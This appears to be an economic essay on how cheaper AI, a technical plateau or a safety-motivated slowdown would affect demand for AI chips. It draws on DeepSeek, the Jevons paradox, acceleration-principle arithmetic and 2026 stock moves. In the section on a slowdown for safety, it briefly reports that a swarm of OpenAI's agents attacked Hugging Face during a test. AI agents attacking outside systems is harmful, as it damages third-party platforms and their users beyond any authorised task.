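Investors had to guess whether cheaper AI would lower or raise demand for chips in January 2025, when a Chinese company called DeepSeek seemed to have made advanced AI far cheaper. In December 2024 it had released V3, a language model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Processing a token therefore takes about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all the parameters would. In January DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through problems step by step. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that R1 cost about a tenth as much to use as similar models at the time. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and offered the public a free assistant.

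The cost of training V3 drew the most attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts it at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek ran to choose V3's design. At other developers, such work takes more compute than the final run. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, which DeepSeek disclosed when *Nature* published its paper on R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

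Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek as a whole had spent far more than the cost of training its V3 model. The company reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which he valued at about $1 billion, according to BGR. Nobody had confirmed the number of chips, and Amodei runs a competitor. His other argument, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, does not depend on that number. He said the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he thought it was worse than them by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in training cost. Together, these two factors mean that a model like V3 would have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much to train as the American models.

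Investors reacted to DeepSeek as if it were a break with the trend. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January 2025, according to Evans (2025) in *Why it's not over for Nvidia or these mega-cap tech stocks*. The company lost $593 billion of its market value, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*. If developers could train a leading model for a few million dollars and run it for a tenth of the usual price, they might not need the chips they had planned to buy.

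Many people in the industry, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied with Jevons's argument that cheaper AI would be used so much more that demand for chips would rise. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash, and three times as much in the quarter to October 2026.

*Photons = Tokens* treats the growth after DeepSeek as an example of the Jevons paradox. The growth shows that the investors who sold in January were wrong about the next two years, but cheaper AI may not have caused it. Models also became much more capable during that time, so A in the formula rose while c fell.

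The effect of lower prices is hard to separate from the effects of better models and wider adoption in the figures for 2025. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number used grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold (Fortune, 2026). If lower prices caused all of that growth, the price elasticity ε was about 2.5, a very strong rebound. But the figures also fit an ε of 0.5 if A, the demand at a given price, rose 3.9-fold because models could do more and more companies had learned to use them. In that case, efficiency alone would have reduced demand for chips, but capability and diffusion more than made up for it. Bain's analysts pointed to upgrades to better models and to agents that use more tokens per request.

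Supply also limited chip sales, and customers had ordered some of these chips before DeepSeek drew much attention outside China. The venture capital firm a16z invests in AI and favours the Jevons argument in *Jevons or Bust*, but it too found it hard to say whether price had been holding demand back.

The previous section's calculation gives a better reason why cheaper training did not cut developers' demand for research chips. In that calculation, the best share of a developer's budget to spend on research depends only on how strongly extra research compute raises revenue. A method that makes research compute ten times as productive multiplies revenue by the same factor whatever share the developer chooses, so the best share stays the same and the developer trains a better model with the same money. The developer would cut its research budget only if its expected revenue fell, for instance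 because rivals could copy its models cheaply and drive down prices.

### Old capability and new capability

The formula for the rebound effect assumes that customers could already buy the work at some price. That is reasonable for a customer who pays less each year to translate the same kind of document, but not for a task that no model could do last year, which had no earlier price. When a model can first do such a task, all the resulting use is new demand, whatever the value of ε.

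Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on compute for tasks that existing models do well. Better algorithms and chips cut the cost of each task to a quarter. With a price elasticity of demand (ε) of 0.5, customers double their use and spend $50 million on these tasks. Total spending rises only if they also spend more than $50 million on tasks that have just become possible.

OpenRouter's customers used falling prices to buy better models in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price these customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025. The median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 in December on an index that combines eight tests. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the most advanced models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each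 year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell.

Single releases complicate this picture. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell almost as much as use of the new one rose, so the better model created little extra demand in its first weeks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and its use added to that of other popular models instead of replacing it. This is some evidence that cheap access to existing capability can expand use by itself. But Demirer and colleagues tracked total use on one platform, where new customers may have come from elsewhere, and their twenty-day window is too short to see a company build a product around a better model.

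Cheaper compute can also improve an existing model's answers. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that customers of reasoning models never reach a natural point where they have enough compute, since a longer chain of reasoning can always produce a better answer. This is plausible for hard mathematical problems but less convincing for routine work, where an answer is soon as good as the customer needs. For other work, the cost of each further improvement will at some point exceed its value.

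### Whether small, cheap models are good enough

Some researchers expect most customers to reach that point soon. An essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that a model with ordinary human intelligence is good enough for most businesses, because people with ordinary intelligence do nearly all of today's jobs. An open model of that quality would have to be trained only once. The essay compares AI with personal computers. In the 1990s new software kept making old computers feel slow, so buyers looked for the latest Intel processor. Then computers became fast enough for browsing, email and video, and most people stopped caring which chip they had. The essay predicts that demand for chips to train large models will fall in a similar way. Demand for inference would rise, but much of it would move to chips in phones and laptops.

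A model that does well on single questions may still be too unreliable for long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An improvement that few chatbot users would notice can therefore make an agent reliable enough for a company to delegate a whole day's work to it. Companies may also want AI to do more than replace existing staff, for example in drug research.

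Customers' purchases give each side some support. Open models cost nearly 90% less than closed ones with the same test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. But open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from about 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, and was back at 25% by December. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February, so customers switch to new models quickly, but not all of them switch to the best one. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on the index, while about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less.

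Which model customers choose depends on the task. On OpenRouter, they used models with an average score of 0.51 for programming, which made up nearly half of recent tokens, and 0.32 for translation. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help with appearing in search results and $0.17 for translation. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a similar division in a theoretical model, where customers with little to gain from AI adopt cheap open models and those with the most to gain stay with premium ones.

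There is less evidence from 2026. In July Axios reported that customers seemed much more interested in price than before, and that cheap Chinese open models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The response to the Luna and Terra discounts fits that report. But use of Sol jumped as soon as it too went on sale at half price on 17 August, so some customers had wanted the better model and found it too expensive. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing in the third quarter, although the company charges some of the highest prices in the industry. No public data for 2026 show which models companies across the market pay for, and an unusually large share of OpenRouter's customers are start-ups and programmers.

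Chip demand depends less on each model's share of tokens than on the compute used to generate them. A million output tokens cost $1.20 from Luna after the July price cut and $50 from Fable 5. If customers bought output only from these two models, Fable 5 would account for half of their spending with just 2.3% of the tokens. Its share of the compute would be smaller than its share of spending if Anthropic earns a higher margin on it, but small models could still handle most requests while large ones used most of the chips.

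*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple model to calculate when cheap AI would catch up with the largest AI models. A user has a fixed budget, and the cost of running an AI model of a given size keeps falling. Each tenfold fall in cost lets the user run an AI model ten times as large, until the budget covers the largest one available. How long that takes depends on how fast the largest models grow.

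## What happens to chip sales if models improve more slowly

Slower progress would hit chip makers harder than the people who use their chips, because chip makers sell only additions to the installed base and replacements for old chips. Suppose 100 chips are in service at the start of a year. Buyers replace a fifth of them and double the base, so they buy 100 + 20 = 120 chips. The next year starts with 200 chips in service, and sales in that year depend on how fast the base keeps growing:

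| Growth of the base in the second year | Chips added | Chips replaced | Sales | Chips in service at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 40 | 240 | 400 |
| 40% | 80 | 40 | 120 | 280 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 80 | 240 |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

The number of chips in use has to grow by 40% for sales to stay level. If growth slows to 20%, sales fall by a third, although more chips are in use than ever. If growth stops, sales fall by two-thirds, even if every chip is still fully used. Economists call this dependence of sales on growth the acceleration principle, and it applies to any long-lived equipment.

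AI chips are an extreme case because the installed base of computing capacity has been growing fast. If the base grows 2.5-fold in a year and almost no chips are retired, it has to grow another 60% the next year for chip makers to sell the same amount of capacity. Because each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, the base would have to grow 78% to keep spending on chips level.

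Replacement orders would add little to sales at first. If chips last five years, those due for replacement next year were bought about five years ago. In a fleet that has grown 2.5-fold every year, they make up less than 2% of the total, compared with a fifth in a fleet of constant size. Most replacement orders would come years later, when the chips bought during the boom wore out. Some buyers would replace chips sooner, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity and many sites have no power to spare.

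The present shortage would limit the effect on chip sales for a while. In August 2026, Nvidia could supply growth of only about 70%, while its customers' forecasts pointed to 100%, so customers could have cut their planned purchases by about 15% before Nvidia had any unsold chips.

Beyond that, sales depend on how much of the growth in AI use comes from better models. They also depend on why progress slows. Developers might run out of ways to improve their models, they might agree or be forced to slow down for safety, or one developer might stop while the others continue.

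### A technical plateau

If models stopped getting better, research compute might rise at first, as developers tried more ideas for improving them, but it would then fall. In the formula given earlier, the best share of compute to use for research is g ÷ (1 + g), where g measures how strongly extra research raises revenue. If g dropped from 1 to 0.25, that share would drop from a half to a fifth. Training compute would probably fall faster, since a developer gains little from a run ten times as large if customers cannot tell the new model from the old one.

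Inference would keep growing as more companies adopted AI and existing customers found more uses for it. But developers would also put more effort into delivering the same capability with less compute per task. Rivals and open models would catch up with the leaders and push prices down towards cost. Lower prices would increase use, though nobody knows the price elasticity well enough to say whether the extra use would offset the compute saved. Lower profits would leave developers with less money for chips.

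Chip makers would have few other customers if AI companies bought fewer chips. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, explains that new manufacturing processes cost billions of dollars and new plants tens of billions. Customers outside AI are reluctant to pay the resulting higher prices, and much of the technology in AI processors has little other use. In the quarter to October 2026, data centres accounted for 93% of Nvidia's revenue.

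Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, also saw signs in July 2025 that progress was stalling. He cited reports that Microsoft was pausing data-centre projects and that Meta, Amazon and Google had cut their GPU orders. Models have improved greatly since then, and those four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. His argument that the chip industry depends on AI still holds, but the reported cuts were a poor guide to the next year's spending.

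### A slowdown for safety

Developers might also choose to improve models more slowly than they could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to do so. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, during a test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among developers in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes authoritarian governments.

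Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, while President Trump opposed it. In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he wants rules that block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.

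Such a slowdown would affect demand for chips less than a plateau would. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants developers to use the extra time to study the models they have, so they would still use their research chips, but for different experiments. Training runs would come later. For a developer that builds a new generation every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. Inference would continue and could use chips that would otherwise sit idle before the next run.

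During an agreed slowdown, a cloud company can expect better models after the delay, so it may want to keep its place in the queue for chips. It has little reason to prepare for better models after a plateau, because they may never come.

The effect of regulation on chip sales would depend heavily on the exact rules. Requiring tests before a model is released would hardly change chip orders, but capping the size of training runs would reduce demand for the largest clusters. Limiting data centre construction would cut sales even if models kept improving at the same pace.

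### One developer stopping alone

A developer that stops training on its own risks losing its customers to a rival with a better model. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year and spend $4 billion of it on training. If only one of them stops, half of its revenue moves to the other. Leaving aside all other costs, each developer's profit in billions of dollars is:

| | The rival trains | The rival stops |
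|---|---|---|
| The developer trains | 6 | 11 |
| The developer stops | 5 | 10 |

The developer and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by training whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both stopped.

Some evidence suggests that customers switch models. The most popular models on OpenRouter change within months, and Anthropic's growth slowed during what Mowshowitz sees as a weak period for its models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. He argued in September that a coordinated slowdown would avoid this sacrifice.

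If one developer stops training new models, chip makers lose few sales. Its rivals keep training, and they need more inference chips to serve the customers who switch to them. The developer that stopped still has to pay for the compute it has committed to, so it will probably use it for inference or rent it out.

If every developer stops training better models, customers have no better model to switch to, so no developer loses customers by stopping. In the example, the two developers keep their revenue and their combined training budgets fall by $8 billion. But the example assumes that better models only move customers between developers. If training by both also created enough new uses to raise each developer's revenue to $17 billion, each would earn $13 billion after training costs, compared with $10 billion if both stopped. Developers would then have a reason to continue even without rivals.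 The industry's recent revenue growth suggests that this second case is closer to the truth.

An agreement would also have to include nearly everyone who could train a competitive model, and each member would be tempted to cheat. This is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies before any limits take effect.

### Would the largest buyers stop building?

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, expects the hyperscalers to "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have" if progress slows (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Their revenue could keep rising as customers used the capacity already built, while their capital expenditure fell. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses, kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged.

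Another technology analyst, Dan Ives, doubts that spending will fall. He argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, then Meta, software companies and other model developers can use the time to catch up. Chinese developers are not slowing down, and one of them, Z.AI, raised another $5 billion that weekend. Amodei's view of diffusion is another reason to expect continued building, because it implies that most of the demand for today's models has yet to arrive.

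A version of the earlier example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that 40 of the 200 chips do research and training, and the other 160 do inference and other work. This is close to the real proportion at the end of 2025 if the five largest developers used half of their compute for research and training. With a fifth of all chips replaced, sales in the second year would be as follows, compared with 120 in the first:

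| Growth of inference | Research and training unchanged | Research and training halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 36 |
| 50% | 120 | 100 |
| 100% | 200 | 180 |

Halving the number of chips used for research and training reduces sales by 20 chips, because developers can use the freed chips for inference instead of buying new ones. Slowing the growth of inference from 50% to 10% reduces sales by 64 chips. Luria's prediction therefore depends mainly on how fast people would adopt existing models if no better ones arrived.

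To keep spending on chips level, use of AI would have to grow by the 78% a year calculated above if algorithms stopped becoming more efficient. Wider adoption might well provide that growth for a few years. If algorithms kept cutting the compute per task by a factor of about 3.2 a year, use would have to grow 5.7-fold each year. By Bain's count, the number of tokens grew about that fast in 2025, when better models were bringing in new work all year.

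Developers trying to catch up with the leader would still use some chips for training, but only for a limited time. The cost of training a model of a given quality has been falling several-fold a year, so each follower needs less compute than the leader did. Chinese developers would add little to Nvidia's sales as long as the company expects to sell no data-centre processors to China. As more developers reach the same level, competition also lowers the prices they can charge.

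But Luria's "stop" could not happen immediately, because hyperscalers would first have to fulfill their purchase commitments, $924 billion in Google's case, and serve the customers already waiting. Luria did not think a real slowdown had begun, because no developer had announced a halt to training. He thought developers would either all race ahead or all agree to slow down.

### How investors reacted in September 2026

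Share prices give some idea of what investors thought would happen. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which follows large chip companies listed in the United States, moved sharply several times that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Change in the chip index | News that day or just before |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | −5.9% | Heads of AI companies call for slower progress |
| 22 October | −6.7% | Investors doubt that AI spending will pay off |
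| 5 November | −12.25% | Elections raise fears of limits on data centres |
| 20 November | −10.7% | Doubts about AI spending and troubles at Nvidia |
| 30 November | +2.7% | Anthropic delays a training run |

Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on Monday 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). Roytburg found that several of Nvidia's largest customers rose that morning, with Google's parent company, Alphabet, up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, though Amazon fell 1.6%. The sector that includes Alphabet and Meta closed 2.79% higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

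This split fits Luria's view, since companies that spend less on chips keep more cash. Ives's view explains why Meta and Microsoft might gain, since they would have a chance to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. But they would need chips to do that, so on his view chip makers should not have lost much. Most investors seem to have thought that companies would buy fewer chips if progress slowed.

Shares in equipment makers fell even further than Nvidia's. ASML's fell 7.25%, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (in the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, 2026). The acceleration principle would predict this, because ASML's customers buy machines mainly to expand their output. Its sales therefore depend on the growth of chip sales, just as Nvidia's depend on the growth of AI use.

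Software stocks rose, with ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday up between 4% and 7.4% and the security company CrowdStrike up nearly 14%, according to the Chinese business reporter 罗 (2026) in *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”*. Investors may have thought that slower progress would give these companies more time to adapt.

There was other bad news at the same time. Brent crude oil settled at $105.68 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at 88%. High interest rates hurt companies whose profits are far in the future and neoclouds that borrow to buy chips. But more shares rose than fell in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so oil and interest rates do not easily explain why chip makers did so much worse than their customers.

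Chip shares had also been weak before the essay. According to 第一财经, Nvidia lost about 8% in the five trading days to 14 September, including about 5% before the weekend. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% on the Monday, but Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027. The September reaction is decent evidence of what investors feared, but it cannot show how much of the fall the essay caused.

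Analysts mostly expected the effect to be brief. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported the day before that demand for chips, energy and computing power still exceeded supply.

### The sell-off in November

The falls in November were much larger, but they had little to do with slower progress in AI. Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026) reports that US chip shares had their worst sell-off since 2020 on 5 November. The chip index lost 12.25%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). Americans had just voted in the midterm elections, and investors were asking whether the winners would restrict data-centre building, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026). Such limits would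 reduce chip sales even if models kept improving, because buyers would have fewer places to put the chips.

A week later, on 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned with immediate effect over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud provider under investigation for alleged breaches of export controls. Almazora (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears*, reports that Colette Kress took over temporarily and that the research firm Bernstein halved its target for the share price.

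Anthropic listed its shares on Thursday 19 November, in the largest public offering on record. That day a short-seller, an investor who profits when a share falls, published a critical report on AMD, whose shares dropped sharply. The sell-off spread on Friday. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) gives the closing figures from the Associated Press. Nvidia fell 13.8%, AMD 13.3%, Micron 13.9% and Broadcom 12.1%, while the S&P 500 lost 3.7%. Anthropic fell 9.1% on its second day of trading.

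Troise and Veiga attribute the fall to doubts about AI companies' high valuations and heavy spending, to the election results and to Huang's departure. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) adds reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounts. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. But bond yields fell that Friday, so a jump in borrowing costs that day cannot explain the fall in stocks.

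Financing was another worry. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reports concern that Anthropic's revenue would not grow fast enough to cover its $900.9 billion in spending commitments. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies said investors feared that Nvidia would stop backing the neoclouds that buy its chips. He thought the most speculative part of the demand for compute might disappear without that backing.

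The "slowdown" in these reports was in spending. AI progress was speeding up that same month, at least by METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, so chip shares can evidently crash even while models are improving faster. The hyperscalers did not gain as they had in September. Meta and Microsoft were both down more than 1% before the market opened on 20 November.

Nvidia's shares then rose 30% on Monday 23 November, when Huang returned, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026). Chip shares lost most of that day's gain on Tuesday (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*). Neither Huang's departure nor his return changed what AI models could do or how many chips customers had ordered.

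### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to give itself time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic would also try a 14-day version of the waiting period Amodei had proposed for the whole industry.

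That day, the chip index rose 2.74%, Nvidia 1.37% and Micron 6.73% (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). Anthropic closed 15.86% higher.

This is what one would expect if a single developer's delay hardly affects total demand. The delay was also short and covered only the pretraining of one model (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Anthropic's other research and its service to customers continued. Shares in Alphabet, whose models compete with Anthropic's, rose 7.4%. That fits the idea that rivals gain when one developer waits, but Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, which had just become more valuable.

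Other news could also have moved prices. Reuters had reported that Anthropic's AI had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and security companies' shares rose by 8% to 12%. Some investors may have bought because prices were low, since Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before and chip shares were far below their October peak. The rise on 30 November is therefore weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. It does not contradict their reaction in September, when they were considering a slowdown by the whole industry.

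### Share prices and orders

A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, how heavily they discount distant profits, and how much risk they will accept, so it can fall a long way even if this year's orders don't change. Suppose investors believe that an industry-wide halt would halve Nvidia's value. Raising their estimate of the chance of a halt by about 7 percentage points would then be enough to lower the share price by 3.4%.

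Large moves were also common that autumn. Chip stocks fell by more than 10% for a second straight month, which had not happened since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The SOX index fell by 6.4% on 4 December, a day after passing 10,000 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). In the twelve weeks after 14 September, the index had at least four daily falls larger than the one on that day. With prices this unsettled, the difference between how chip makers' and their customers' shares moved on one day is more informative than the size of the fall.

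Spending plans sometimes moved opposite to share prices. By the time the chip index dropped 6.7% on 22 October, Meta had raised the low end of its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion that month, but only because its suppliers were late. On 1 December, after the worst of the sell-off, Nvidia repeated its forecast of 75% revenue growth.

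Deutscher's and Morningstar's reports on the November sell-off don't name any large buyer of AI chips that had cut its orders. Wood said there was no compelling evidence yet that spending had peaked. Micron had already sold 75% of the memory it could make in 2027, and its chief executive expected the shortage to get worse that year. But Deutscher reports cancelled and delayed orders at Ambarella, a small maker of chips that analyse images in cameras and other devices. Ambarella's customers were short of money because memory had become so expensive, largely because of the AI build-out.

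Companies rarely announce changes to individual orders, so some buyers may have cut back without anyone reporting it. Any cuts would also take time to appear in chip makers' accounts. Amazon's latest agreement with Nvidia, for example, covers deliveries until the middle of 2028, and a buyer with a similar agreement that became more cautious in late 2026 would probably start by ordering less for delivery after it ends.

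## What demand would look like if AI became a routine necessity

If AI already did so much ordinary work that firms and households needed compute as they need electricity, chip sales would depend much less on how capable the next model was. An insurer might use AI to check every claim, and a clinic might use it to write up every visit. Neither could easily go back, because the people who used to do that work would have left or taken on other jobs.

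If AI became a routine necessity, demand for chips would depend on how much work people do each day. Even if developers stopped improving their models, work such as processing claims would still require chips. Customers would also react less to price, much as few offices turn off the lights when electricity costs 10% more.

If demand reacts weakly to price, companies that rent out chips can charge more without losing much business, but gains in AI efficiency hurt chip makers. With a price elasticity of 0.2, halving the compute needed per task would cut total compute use by 43%.

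Sales could also be much lower than during the build-up. Once everyone has the compute they need, buyers only replace old chips and add enough to keep pace with economic growth. If a fifth of chips wear out each year and the amount of work grows by 3%, new chips make up about 23% of the installed base, compared with 60–70% in recent years. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, replacing the same amount of compute costs 23% less each year. Chip makers' revenue would then shrink unless people kept finding more work for AI.

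### How many chips a billion workers would need

Suppose one billion workers rely on AI and each keeps one accelerator as powerful as an H100 busy. Suppose also that each accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of the data centre, and lasts five years. Buyers would then have to replace 200 million accelerators a year, at a cost of $8 trillion. If ten workers shared each accelerator, the annual cost would be $0.8 trillion.

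| Workers per accelerator | Accelerators in service | Power | Yearly cost, 3-year life | Yearly cost, 5-year life | Yearly cost, 7-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1,100 GW | $13 trillion | $8 trillion | $5.7 trillion |
| 10 | 100 million | 110 GW | $1.3 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.57 trillion |
| 100 | 10 million | 11 GW | $0.13 trillion | $0.08 trillion | $0.06 trillion |

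The power figures assume 1.1 kilowatts per accelerator, which Epoch AI estimates was the average for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI then had around a billion users and served them with about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users. Even the ten-to-one case therefore needs over a hundred times as much compute per person as OpenAI used then.

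The more work each worker delegates, the fewer workers can share an accelerator. In the earlier example, an agent took 5.6 hours on an H100 to do a day's work, so a chip running day and night could do about four such tasks a day. Ten workers could share it if each delegated one task every two or three days. To keep the chip busy alone, a worker would have to delegate four days' worth of work every day. Better algorithms let the same chip do more tasks, so it can serve more workers or take on more work from each.

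The ten-to-one case is therefore much easier to imagine, but it would bring chip makers little or no growth. The four largest hyperscalers already plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, although some of that is unrelated to AI. The market research firm IDC, cited in the newsletter *Weekly*, expects investment in AI infrastructure to pass $1 trillion by 2029. A billion people could depend on AI for a large part of their work without requiring more spending than that.

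### Is $40,000 a realistic price?

The assumed price is slightly low for the chips in use at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. An H100-equivalent uses 1.1 kilowatts, so at that rate it costs about $48,000, which would raise the $8 trillion to $9.6 trillion.

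Nvidia's newest chips cost far more but also do more work. Young Liu, the chairman of the server maker Foxconn, expects a one-gigawatt data centre with Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. It would hold up to 3,557 racks, each with 72 GPUs and costing about $9.1 million. The whole data centre would cost roughly $180,000 per GPU. A Rubin GPU would have to do the work of at least 4.6 H100s to bring the cost of an H100-equivalent down to $40,000.

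Part of the price reflects the memory shortage. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that memory accounts for $2 million of the cost of an Nvidia Vera Rubin rack, over five times as much as in the previous generation, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. If memory became plentiful again, accelerators would get cheaper.

A separate Epoch AI model estimates that a hyperscaler pays $8.5 billion a year to own and run a one-gigawatt AI data centre, including electricity, staff and the cost of capital. That is about $9,300 a year for an accelerator that uses 1.1 kilowatts, close to the $8,000 in the example. The data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven, so the useful life of a chip matters at least as much as the remaining uncertainty about its price.

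### The wages and gigawatts in Amodei's interview

Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel tried a similar calculation in early 2026. Patel started from the roughly $50 trillion the world pays in wages each year. Compute costing $8 trillion would equal 16% of that, and compute costing $0.8 trillion would equal 1.6%.

Rich countries and well-paid occupations could justify a chip per worker long before the rest of the world. The average worker earns about $14,000 a year ($50 trillion spread over about 3.6 billion workers). If wages reflect what people produce, an accelerator costing $8,000 a year would have to raise that worker's output by more than half to pay for itself. Someone who earns $80,000 would need to produce only 10% more. If ten workers shared the accelerator, the required gains would be 6% and 1%.

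Customers would also have to pay more than the cost of the chips. Anthropic spent almost 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, $8 trillion of compute would require about $13 trillion of revenue, equal to a quarter of all wages.

Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that this figure was roughly tripling every year. At that rate, the industry would build 30–40 gigawatts in 2027, about 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, so the capacity built in 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year to use. Cumulative capacity would pass the 110 gigawatts of the ten-to-one case in 2028 and the 1,100 gigawatts of one accelerator per worker in 2030.

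But Amodei's price spreads the cost of a data centre over its life, while builders have to pay for the chips at the start. At Epoch AI's $44 billion per gigawatt, building 300 gigawatts in 2029 would cost $13 trillion, about 12% of the world's current annual output of $110 trillion. Another two years of tripling would raise the annual cost to about $119 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year.

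Amodei accepted that the economy limits how fast compute can grow. He thought AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, far below the growth rate of compute. If compute became most of the economy's output, it could grow no faster than the economy.

His starting figure may have been too low. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarises an interview in which Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. The tripling, however, may be too fast. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but power grows more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt.

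### How automation could pay for more chips

Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to estimate how much the world should invest in compute if AI could eventually do every job. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. The resulting compute automates work, which raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more compute.

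The model counts "effective compute", which is the chips' raw capacity multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms they run. Each year it changes by:

gC − 0.3C + I × H × S

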